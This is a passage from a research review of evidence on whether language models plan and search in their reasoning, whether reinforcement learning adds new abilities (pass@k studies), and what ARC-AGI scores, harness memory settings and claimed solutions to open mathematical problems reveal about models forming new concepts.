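- The no-tree rule scores the position after every legal move, whether or not the model wrote about it.
- The myopic rule scores the position after each first move the model considered and ignores everything further ahead.
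- The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the tree and passes the values back by minimax.
- The discount rule gives a position the value (1 − γ) × its own score + γ × the value passed back from below.

Suppose move A leads to a position that scores 3, but the model has found a reply that lowers the score to −5. Move B scores 2, and the worst reply lowers the score to 1. The full-tree rule chooses B, and the myopic rule chooses A. With γ at 0.5, the discount rule gives A a value of −1 and B a value of 1.5, so it chooses B. With γ at 0.1, the values are 2.2 and 1.9, so it chooses A.

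The myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When the two rules disagreed and one of them was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. Earlier research on people playing this game found that a rule using the whole tree predicted their moves better.

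### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A rule can predict choices without describing how a model makes them, so Chen and colleagues also edited the chains of thought of three models and let each model choose again. They found that the written reasoning affects the decision. Deleting the final announcement of the move changed the choice at most 2.1 percent of the time. When they also deleted everything about the chosen move, the choice changed 32.0, 38.8 and 60.2 percent of the time in the three models. When they instead deleted the longest discussion of a rejected move, the choice changed at most 1.2 percent of the time.

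The researchers next put back only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences. The choice then changed in 4.1, 2.5 and 4.5 percent of cases. Putting back the paragraphs that looked further ahead as well lowered these figures only to 3.7, 2.1 and 2.4 percent.

This is good evidence that the later moves have little effect once the rest of the text is there, but weaker evidence that looking ahead was useless. A paragraph that says only that a move looks strong would probably count as shallow, even if the model reached that conclusion by following a long line of play. Chen and colleagues also suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible if the model predicts them badly. If it gets each new position right 90 percent of the time, it gets a line of five moves right only 59 percent of the time.

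The study covers one game and mostly models from 2025. A similar method, used in *TsuGO* (2026), could show whether the result holds elsewhere. *TsuGO* extracts trees from models' reasoning about Go problems and also records the order of the moves, so researchers can count how often a model returns to a move it had dropped.

### Recording where each step starts

A model that writes "let me try a different approach" often doesn't specify which earlier point it is returning to. In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) tested whether this matters on three puzzles: rearranging stacks of blocks (Blocks World), crossing a grid with obstacles (Navigation), and pushing boxes onto targets (Sokoban). They first trained a model with 0.6 billion weights to imitate written-out searches, as in *Stream of Search*, and then trained it further with GRPO, rewarding correct solutions with short searches.

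In one version, each line of the search gave a move and the resulting state. In the other, the states were numbered, and each line also gave the starting state, as in "from state 1, move left to reach state 3". For comparison, the researchers trained the same language model as a value function for an external search program. The value function received only the goal, one state and one possible move at a time. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with the average number of search steps in brackets.

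| Method after reinforcement learning | Blocks World | Navigation | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written search, starting states not named | 97.3 (8.25) | 94.9 (14.80) | 85.9 (63.54) |
| Written search, starting states named | 100.0 (7.31) | 100.0 (14.28) | 89.6 (52.82) |
| External search | 99.8 (8.56) | 100.0 (16.99) | 99.1 (64.08) |

Naming the starting state improved both success and efficiency on every puzzle. The model still solved fewer Sokoban puzzles than the external search, but that search had a program to compute the result of each move. When Kang and colleagues stopped the model from writing illegal moves, it solved 98.9 percent with 54.70 steps.

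The labels also helped the model turn the results of its search into a correct plan. In 71 percent of the Sokoban failures without labels, the search had found a route to the goal, but the model wrote a wrong plan. With labels, there were fewer failures, and this happened in 45 percent of them.

The results support the claim that a search written as one text can use what happened in one branch to guide another. They also show that having this history in the context doesn't guarantee that a model uses it well. Changing the notation helped, without a new network design. But the experiment used only one very small model, and its puzzles have exact states that are easy to number. In a proof or a research project, it is much harder to decide what counts as returning to the same state.

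### Looking ahead inside a network

A network can also look ahead without writing anything, so a shallow chain of thought may underestimate its planning. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, while it chose moves without a tree search. They replaced the network's activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. The network's choice of first move depended unusually strongly on the activations at the square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply. A simple formula applied to the activations also predicted that later move with 92 percent accuracy in positions where the network rated a single line best.

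In 2025, Anthropic reported related evidence that a rhyme planned by Claude 3.5 Haiku affects the words before it. The researchers gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model began the second line, which it normally ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending with "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

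Both experiments intervene on the network, so they are stronger evidence of planning than good chess or good verse alone. But they don't show extensive search. The chess study found one line a few moves long, and the poem involved a couple of candidate words. AlphaGo Zero's network also played far better with search than on its own.

### Success in at least one of many attempts

To find out whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, researchers usually compare a model before and after training by a measure called pass@k. This is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

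pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.02 on each attempt, it has about a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If p = 0, more attempts don't help. Researchers therefore treat pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k at a large k as a rough measure of what a model can solve at all.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. Its average pass@1 is 16 percent and its average pass@256 is 99.7 percent. Training then raises the success rate on A to 90 percent but lowers it on B to 0.1 percent. Average pass@1 rises to 45 percent, but average pass@256 falls to 61 percent because the chance that at least one of 256 attempts solves B is now only 23 percent.

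Even with a large k, the test can miss problems that a model rarely solves. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5 percent chance of solving it in 256 attempts, so the problem would usually count as unsolvable. The model would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance.

Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23 percent of the time. Researchers have to read some of the solutions to check that the reasoning is sound.

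### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. In mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models solved more problems in a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems at k = 128. The pattern was similar in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is almost impossible, and in problems that include images.

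Yue and colleagues also checked the reasoning by hand. Among the hardest school-level problems that the base model answered correctly at least once, 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

As training continued in one run, the share of training problems the model solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Making the trained model's output more random helped slightly, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both were given many attempts. But a smaller model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Training on another model's solutions can therefore teach a model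 methods that training on its own attempts does not.

The researchers made a further claim, that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models. Their evidence was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(− (1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

Here T is the number of tokens in the response y, and x is the problem. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. On two AIME problems, the base model assigned the trained model's responses about the same perplexity as its own lower-perplexity responses.

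Perplexity is a poor test for a new idea, though, because it averages over the whole text. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on a one-token step to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4 percent compared with a token the model was certain of. The solution can therefore have an ordinary perplexity even if the base model would almost never take the step that makes it work.

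Some later experiments have reproduced the pass@k result. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-weight model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. It concludes that the training "does not expand" what a model can solve. That conclusion is too broad, because the drop in pass@64 would be only one problem on a test of 30.

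*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) explains mathematically how training can lower pass@k. It treats a model as a probability distribution over a fixed set of solution strategies. Training multiplies each strategy's probability by a factor and rescales the results. Strategies that work on many problems gain probability at the expense of ones that only a few problems need. Because the theory assumes the set of strategies is fixed, it can't show that training never produces new ones.

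### A few decisive tokens

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's likely answers more likely, a sampling method should be able to do the same without further training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* with power sampling, which aims to draw whole responses in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

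One experiment compared a base model with 4 billion weights to a version trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems, training raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 percent, but power sampling from the base model gave no consistent gain. On easier problems, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, compared with 84.4 percent for the trained model. Sharpening therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement, at least with this method. Power sampling also had trouble with long answers, and more of them ended without a result, so a better sampler might recover more of the improvement.

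The researchers then had the base model write the responses, but replaced its preferred token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This changed about 4 percent of the tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain from training. Each replacement also affects what the base model writes afterwards. The mixed responses were nearly as long as the trained model's and almost twice as long as the base model's.

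Part of the effect came from the first word. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and making the base model start the same way raised its score to 13.2 percent, about a third of the gain. The word contains no mathematics, so it presumably prompts a way of working that the base model already had. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. Zhang and colleagues tried fixed rules for inserting words such as "wait", but these did not reproduce that gain. The trained model had apparently learned when to make certain choices as well as which phrases to use.

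The mixture also solved 67.5 percent of the problems in at least one of 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model alone. So improving single attempts doesn't have to narrow the range of problems solved over many attempts. However, the mixture runs both models at every step, and the comparison doesn't account for the extra computation.

The results fit the view that most of the skill was already in the base model and that training improved its decisions at a few points. But changing a small part of the text can still reflect a large change in ability. For example, a proof may depend on the decision to count black and white squares, even if that decision takes up less than 4 percent of the tokens.

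### Longer training and help from a teacher

ProRL, which Nvidia researchers published in 2025, is the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. Like DeepSeek, they replaced the reference copy from time to time. They reported that the trained model did better than the starting model across a wide range of k, including on some tasks that the starting model failed in every attempt.

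ProRL's gains tended to be largest where the starting model did worst, and on some mathematics tests the range of problems the model could solve did not grow. ProRL is good evidence that reinforcement learning can sometimes extend what a model solves within a realistic number of attempts. It doesn't show that more training steps always help, since ordinary training had almost stopped improving the model used for DeepSearch.

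Longer training can't help a model learn from problems on which every attempt fails, because those problems provide no signal. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, dealt with this by adding a teacher. They sampled 256 attempts per problem to find problems at or just beyond the model's limit, chose 20 of these problems, and trained the model on the teacher's worked solutions. They then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole process three times.

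Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. There were too few new solutions to have covered the methods for every test problem. They also demonstrated general habits, such as exploring several approaches and checking consistency, which may explain much of the gain. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can build on outside help, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have found the same methods without it.

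### Combining known skills

Some researchers teach a model separate skills and test whether it learns to combine them. In a 2025 study, Yuan and colleagues invented functions that change strings of letters and gave the functions meaningless names. After the model had learned the individual functions, reinforcement learning taught it to apply one to the result of another. The model could then handle longer combinations than it had practised.

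A similar method works with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3 to 69.4 percent for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58.5 to 78.4 percent for one with 30 billion.

Training models on the skills separately is often not enough. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to update lists and other data structures. They trained one group on single operations, such as inserting 4 into the list 1, 2, 3, and another on sequences, such as inserting 4, deleting the first item and then inserting 5. On mixed sequences of insertions and deletions, the first group improved little or not at all, while the second improved clearly and stayed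 about as good at single operations.

The difficulty comes partly from accumulated errors. A model that gets each operation right 95 percent of the time completes 20 in a row only 36 percent of the time. But He and colleagues found that switching between skills and combining separate results caused further trouble. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks lets a model practice switching and combining, while training on the parts does not.

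*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter limit. Its models knew two kinds of algebra problem and were trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems. This training helped only when the models had already seen worked examples of two-part chains. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that Yuan and colleagues began training with short combinations, which a model might sometimes solve by chance, whereas a model that fails every long chain gets no signal to learn from.

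Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the number game Countdown in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, treating every part of a solution as a possible reusable skill. Models trained by reinforcement learning could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and with new arrangements of operations. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones. They remained weak at expressions with most of the operations on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), perhaps because the model has to write a before it has worked out the rest.

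Together these studies are good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in new ways when the model succeeds often enough to learn from it. This is a new ability, and it may be enough for many hard problems. But passing a result from one step to the next is a general habit, much like R1-Zero's habit of checking its work, and doesn't by itself produce a new concept such as "balanced".

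### Why neither measure detects a new abstraction

A rise in pass@256 can come entirely from better use of steps the model already knows. Suppose a solution takes six familiar steps, and the base model chooses each with probability 0.1. It then succeeds on average once in a million attempts, and its pass@256 is about 0.03 percent. If training raises each probability to 0.5, the model succeeds on average once in 64 attempts, and its pass@256 is about 98 percent.

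A model can also form a useful abstraction without its pass@256 changing. For example, if it used to solve small domino puzzles by trying many placements and now rejects unbalanced shapes immediately, it solves the same puzzles with much less work.

Search trees are just as hard to interpret. A player who sees that all but two moves are pointless and a beginner who can think of only two may write down trees that look the same. Even a deep tree whose values correctly guide the choice may contain only moves the player already knew.

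An experiment on new abstractions would have to identify a specific abstraction and track it. Researchers could invent puzzles in which a model changes strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing ab with c, bb with ac or cc with bbb, in either direction. The model would get a starting string and 20 targets, only one of which it can reach. The letters a, b and c have hidden weights of 1, 2 and 3, and every rule keeps a string's total weight the same. For example, abbc totals 8 and ccc totals 9, so no sequence of changes turns one into the other. A model that learned the weights could reject the 19 unreachable targets without searching.

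Looking for a quantity that never changes is a standard technique, so a strong model might find these weights at once. The researchers would need to make the hidden quantity more complicated until the model failed on its own but succeeded when they put the quantity in the prompt. That would show that the model could use the idea and had failed because it didn't have it.

The model would then practise, either by keeping a file of notes while its weights stayed fixed or through reinforcement learning. The researchers would look for the quantity in the model's text, and in its activations using the method that found chess concepts in AlphaZero. Once the quantity appeared, they could delete it from the notes or suppress it in the network, and compare the effect with that of removing something else of the same size.

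New puzzles in a fresh session would test whether the model had kept the unit and whether it reduced the search. Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Step-by-Step Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, define a suitable measure, the effective branching factor. If a search with a budget of B attempts succeeds with probability h, it is

1 / (1 − (1 − h)^(1/B))

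This reverses the pass@k formula to give the number of equally likely options that would make the search this hard. With 100 attempts, a rise in success from 20 to 80 percent lowers that number from about 449 to 63. A second set of puzzles, with different rules and weights, would serve as a control. If the model improved just as much on those, it probably became better at searching or at looking for hidden quantities in general.

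The same experiment could distinguish between the two accounts of reinforcement learning. If the quantity already appeared in the base model's rare successes, training only made it more common. If it appeared only after training, and removing it moved the effective branching factor back towards 449, training had formed a new unit. A weighted total is a simple combination of counting and addition, so even the second result would not show whether a model could form the long chains of dependent concepts in Byrnes's linear algebra example.

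## What unfamiliar tasks and unsolved problems reveal about learning new concepts

To test whether a model can form a new concept, researchers need problems it could not have learned to solve in advance. Two sources of such problems are the ARC-AGI tests, whose puzzles have invented rules, and unsolved problems in mathematics. Language models have made fast progress on the ARC-AGI puzzles since 2025, and OpenAI claims one of its models has solved a famous mathematical problem. But a solver can often succeed by combining old concepts in a new way, and companies disclose little about how their systems reach their answers.

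### Inferring an unknown rule

Each task in the first two versions of ARC-AGI consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. For example, the first grid in each pair might contain several shapes, and the second only the shape with the most holes. A solver that describes the grids cell by cell will struggle with this rule, while one that recognises shapes and holes can state it in a few words.

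*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) presents the second version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. According to the paper, every task is unique and requires only basic knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist. The tasks require no language or facts about the world, and people without training can solve all of them.

A few examples usually fit more than one rule. Suppose a solver builds each rule by chaining four operations chosen from 50, which gives 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible rules. If each wrong rule has a 1 in 100 chance of fitting any one example, about six wrong rules will fit all three examples in a task. The solver then has to pick the rule that people would find most natural, which is easier if it already represents the examples in terms of shapes and holes.

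ARC-AGI-3 replaces the examples with small turn-based games. The agent sees a grid, chooses an action and sees what changes. Nobody tells it what the controls do or how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the four abilities this requires: exploring, building a model of the game, working out the goal, and planning.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people, so a score of 30 percent doesn't mean that a model solved 30 percent of the games. People can solve every game, but often not very efficiently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

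### Scores up to November 2026

The best score on ARC-AGI-2 was about 3 percent in May 2025. NVARC won that year's contest with 24 percent, at a cost of $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5 percent.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. The best score was 0.50 percent when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. The table shows some later scores, in percent, from ARC Prize's *Results*.

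| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3 | 97.46 |
| November 5 | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

These scores show that language models can solve such puzzles. But the ARC-AGI-3 column mixes different test conditions, so the scores near 100 percent aren't comparable with the ones from July. GPT-6's score comes from a set-up that uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's context, and the best GPT-6 model scored 62.7 percent without it.

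Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, solves most of the grid tasks but scores almost nothing on the games. In a grid task, someone has already chosen the informative examples, while in a game the agent has to produce them by its own actions and remember what it learned.

ARC Prize also runs contests for open-source systems, with limits on computation. The *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent that scores 100 percent, and ARC Prize scheduled the 2026 results for December 4. Contest entries, including the combination of AlexNot and NVARC, have scored far lower than the companies' models on ARC-AGI-2. At the first checkpoint for the games, ARC Prize (2026) described one entry built around an open-weight model that got its best score with all its added components turned off.

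### How memory changes the score

A harness is the program that connects a model to a test. It shows the model each grid, carries out the model's chosen action, and controls how much the model can see of its earlier actions.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long. The table gives Astra's scores in percent at each level of reasoning effort.

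| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness but almost none with the Provider Adapter. Much of the extra reasoning with the Standard harness may have gone into repeating what Astra had already worked out. This would also explain why Astra used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter on the games it solved with both.

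OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest part of this record once it passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and compacted old messages instead of dropping them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. It solved all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

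Some of the very low scores from the spring may therefore have come from forgetting rather than an inability to learn. A model that works out what a lever does and then forgets has to rediscover it on the next turn. This is strong evidence that the second condition, keeping what one has learned, matters even within a single problem.

It is less clear what the models need to remember, which could be a concept, a half-finished plan, or the position of a wall. Both experiments also changed two things at once, keeping the reasoning and condensing the history. If Astra wrote no hidden reasoning at the lowest effort setting, the adapter had none to preserve, and the rise from 35.2 to 96.7 percent must have come mainly from better handling of the history. But ARC Prize can't see what the preserved state contains, so outsiders can't check whether it includes reasoning.

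Researchers also disagree about which harness is the fairer test. ARC Prize told The Decoder, in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that it leaves out provider-specific settings to compare models fairly. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's records to heavy prompt optimization. That description doesn't fit the adapter well, because OpenAI says it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. People also keep their memories while they play, so a test without memory measures something unusual.

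But a harness can add more than memory. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents claims that score for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness. The model got 30.16 percent in ARC Prize's test. If the claim is right, then in July the model already had most of the ability it needed. However, a developer who has seen the public games can also build knowledge of them into the harness, so the claim needs an independent test on private games.

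### The notation in Astra's notes

Astra's notes give some idea of what it learned during a game. ARC Prize found that it invented a shorthand for each environment. In one game, where the player can lengthen or rotate coloured mechanisms, Astra recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". It also wrote "rotate=(49,18)", which links rotation to the position of its control.

These entries meet all three conditions within the game. Astra forms a unit called "rotate", keeps it in its notes, and then plans with rotations instead of clicks at particular coordinates. But Astra surely had the concept of rotation before the game started. In the game, it learned that there is a rotation control and where to find it. This is useful, but it connects an old concept to a new situation.

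ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It later added programs for the rules of combat, for moving patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened. Building a small library during play is much closer to what DreamCoder does than to AlphaZero's search. But Astra made new tools for each game, and ARC Prize doesn't report testing whether tools from one game help with another.

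Astra also learned from surprisingly few actions. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96.0 percent of levels, and averaged 51.7 percent fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure, because a system that tries actions at random needs many of them. Astra must have understood most of the games quickly to use so few.

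However, this doesn't show that it did little searching. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so Astra could have compared thousands of possible explanations before each move.

The games also don't test whether a system can learn concepts that take people months to understand. ARC Prize's human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes, and a game that an untrained person can learn in that time can't require such a concept. Byrnes's argument about fixed weights is mainly about concepts that take months, so the games don't refute it.

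ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that its games have fixed goals and mechanics that always work the same way, unlike most real-world problems.

### Practice on similar games

A model may also have learned many of the relevant concepts before the test. Once ARC Prize published some of the games, companies could create thousands of similar ones and train on them with reinforcement learning. The private games would still be new, but the model might already know many of their mechanics.

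This question came up in July, when Claude Opus 5 solved five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports Opus 5's results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and the open-weight model Kimi K3, and it improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3.

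One of the Witness puzzles used common game mechanics, and Opus 5 stated its hidden rules before making a move. Another combined rules in a less familiar way, and Opus 5 did worse on it than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on the genre, although he can't tell from the test what Anthropic trained it on.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a bad result on one unusual puzzle could be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, though by less.

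The evidence thus supports a real improvement, but a narrower one than the headline score suggests. An ability shouldn't be dismissed because a model acquired it by practice, since AlphaGo Zero learned all its concepts that way. But if a model learned its concepts during training, success in a game shows that it can select and combine them, not that it can form a new one while it plays.

### Right answers from unintended rules

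A model can also reach a correct answer using a rule that the puzzle's designer didn't intend. In 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues examined this with ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles grouped by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They had several reasoning models state the rule behind each answer, then judged whether the rule captured the intended concept.

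When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy, but their rules captured the intended concept far less often than people's did and often relied on superficial patterns. When the models received images, their accuracy fell sharply, but they still stated many correct rules that they failed to apply correctly. Accuracy alone therefore overestimates the models' ability to abstract from text and may underestimate their ability to abstract from images.

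Suppose a puzzle asks for the largest object in a grid. A text version of the grid usually represents each colour by a digit, and the largest object may happen to have the highest digit in every example. A model could then answer correctly by using the rule "keep the object with the highest number", without comparing sizes. A researcher can detect this by giving the highest digit to the smallest object.

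The study has an important limitation, because a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. The models also date from 2025, and ARC Prize scores newer ones only on their answers, so it is unclear how far the problem persists. ARC-AGI-3 probably makes shortcuts less useful, because an agent has to act on its rule many times and a rule that works only by coincidence will usually fail eventually. Astra's notes are also better evidence than an explanation written after the fact, since it relied on them to choose its next actions.

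### Unsolved mathematics

A company can't train its model on the answer to an unsolved problem, but it can be hard to establish that a problem is unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers.

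OpenAI has since made a much bigger claim in a July 2026 post about ARC-AGI-3, which lists the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s, among those that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved. The conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. It says that if removing a single edge from a graph never separates two points that were connected before, then one can choose a collection of closed loops that together use every edge exactly twice. A cube is an easy case, because the outlines of its six faces are closed loops and each edge belongs to two faces.

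A good concept can make whole families of graphs just as easy. Suppose three edges meet at every point, and we can colour the edges so that each point has one red, one green and one blue edge. The red and green edges then form closed loops, because exactly two of them meet at every point. The same is true of the red and blue edges, and of the green and blue edges. Each edge is in exactly two of these three collections of loops, as the conjecture requires.

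Graphs that have no such colouring are the difficult ones. A proof could handle them by combining existing tools or by introducing a new idea that simplifies them the way colouring simplifies the other graphs. OpenAI's post mentions the result only to contrast it with the model's low puzzle scores, and doesn't discuss which kind of proof it is.

If the proof is correct, a language model has solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about half a century. This would refute the claim that solving such problems requires a different kind of system, unless OpenAI used one. But it would not show that the model formed a new concept. Experts can overlook a combination of known ideas for decades, especially if the proof is long or the ideas come from fields that few people know equally well.

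Checking a proof doesn't show whether its ideas are new either, even if Lean confirms the reasoning. This limit would apply to any Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. In November 2026, the blogger thezvi mentioned a claimed Lean proof of it, obtained with the help of Claude, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He had not yet covered the claim in detail, so his remark is not evidence that the proof is correct.

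Mathematicians would have to judge whether a proof introduces a new concept by reading it and comparing its definitions with earlier work. They could also check how much each definition shortens the proof, much as DreamCoder favors functions that shorten its programs. A definition that a proof uses only once is probably just a label. The best evidence would be other people using the new definition to solve different problems, though this could take years.

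### Finding out which mechanism is responsible

Language models went from near-zero to near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 within months, which people who think reinforcement learning is enough can cite as evidence. Those who favour separate search or continual learning can reply that the companies may have added these methods. Neither side can rule out the other's explanation until the companies publish their designs.

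Companies could make these results much easier to interpret by disclosing how many candidate actions or proofs their systems generated for each one used, whether a second network scored them, whether any weights changed during the test, and how much the model had trained on similar games. If Astra wrote a single chain of thought with fixed weights, its scores would be strong evidence that a language model can learn at least small new systems of rules without a separate search program. If a learned value function chose among hundreds of attempts, the scores would instead support combining language models with search.

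Researchers could also separate the effects of the two memory settings without knowing how the model works, by running the same games with both settings, with neither, and with each one alone. OpenAI has published GPT-5.6 Sol's results with neither setting (13.3 percent) and with both (38.3 percent). If the model scored 36 percent when it only kept its reasoning and 15 percent when it only used compaction, most of the benefit would come from its earlier thoughts. If those two scores were reversed, the model's main problem would have been losing its record of the game.

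The deletion test suggested for the string puzzles would also work on Astra's notes. If deleting every mention of rotation made Astra go back to trying single clicks, but deleting an equally long list of positions did not, Astra had probably been using the concept of rotation to plan.

Testing whether a model keeps concepts between problems would need a different set of games. Suppose ten games look unrelated but share an invented mechanic, such as objects that swap places whenever their distances from a wall add up to seven. The model would play nine of them and keep its notes. It would then play the tenth with those notes, with equally long notes from games without the mechanic, or with no notes. If the notes from the nine games reduced the number of actions much more than the notes from the other games did, the model would have carried over something specific about the mechanic.

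Even that mechanic would be easy to explain in a sentence. To test Byrnes's argument, the games would need a series of ideas, each depending on the one before, that took people weeks to master. Researchers could then compare a model that has fixed weights and only its notes to rely on with a copy that also trains on its own attempts. If the fixed-weight model kept pace throughout the series, Byrnes would be wrong about the limits of fixed weights.
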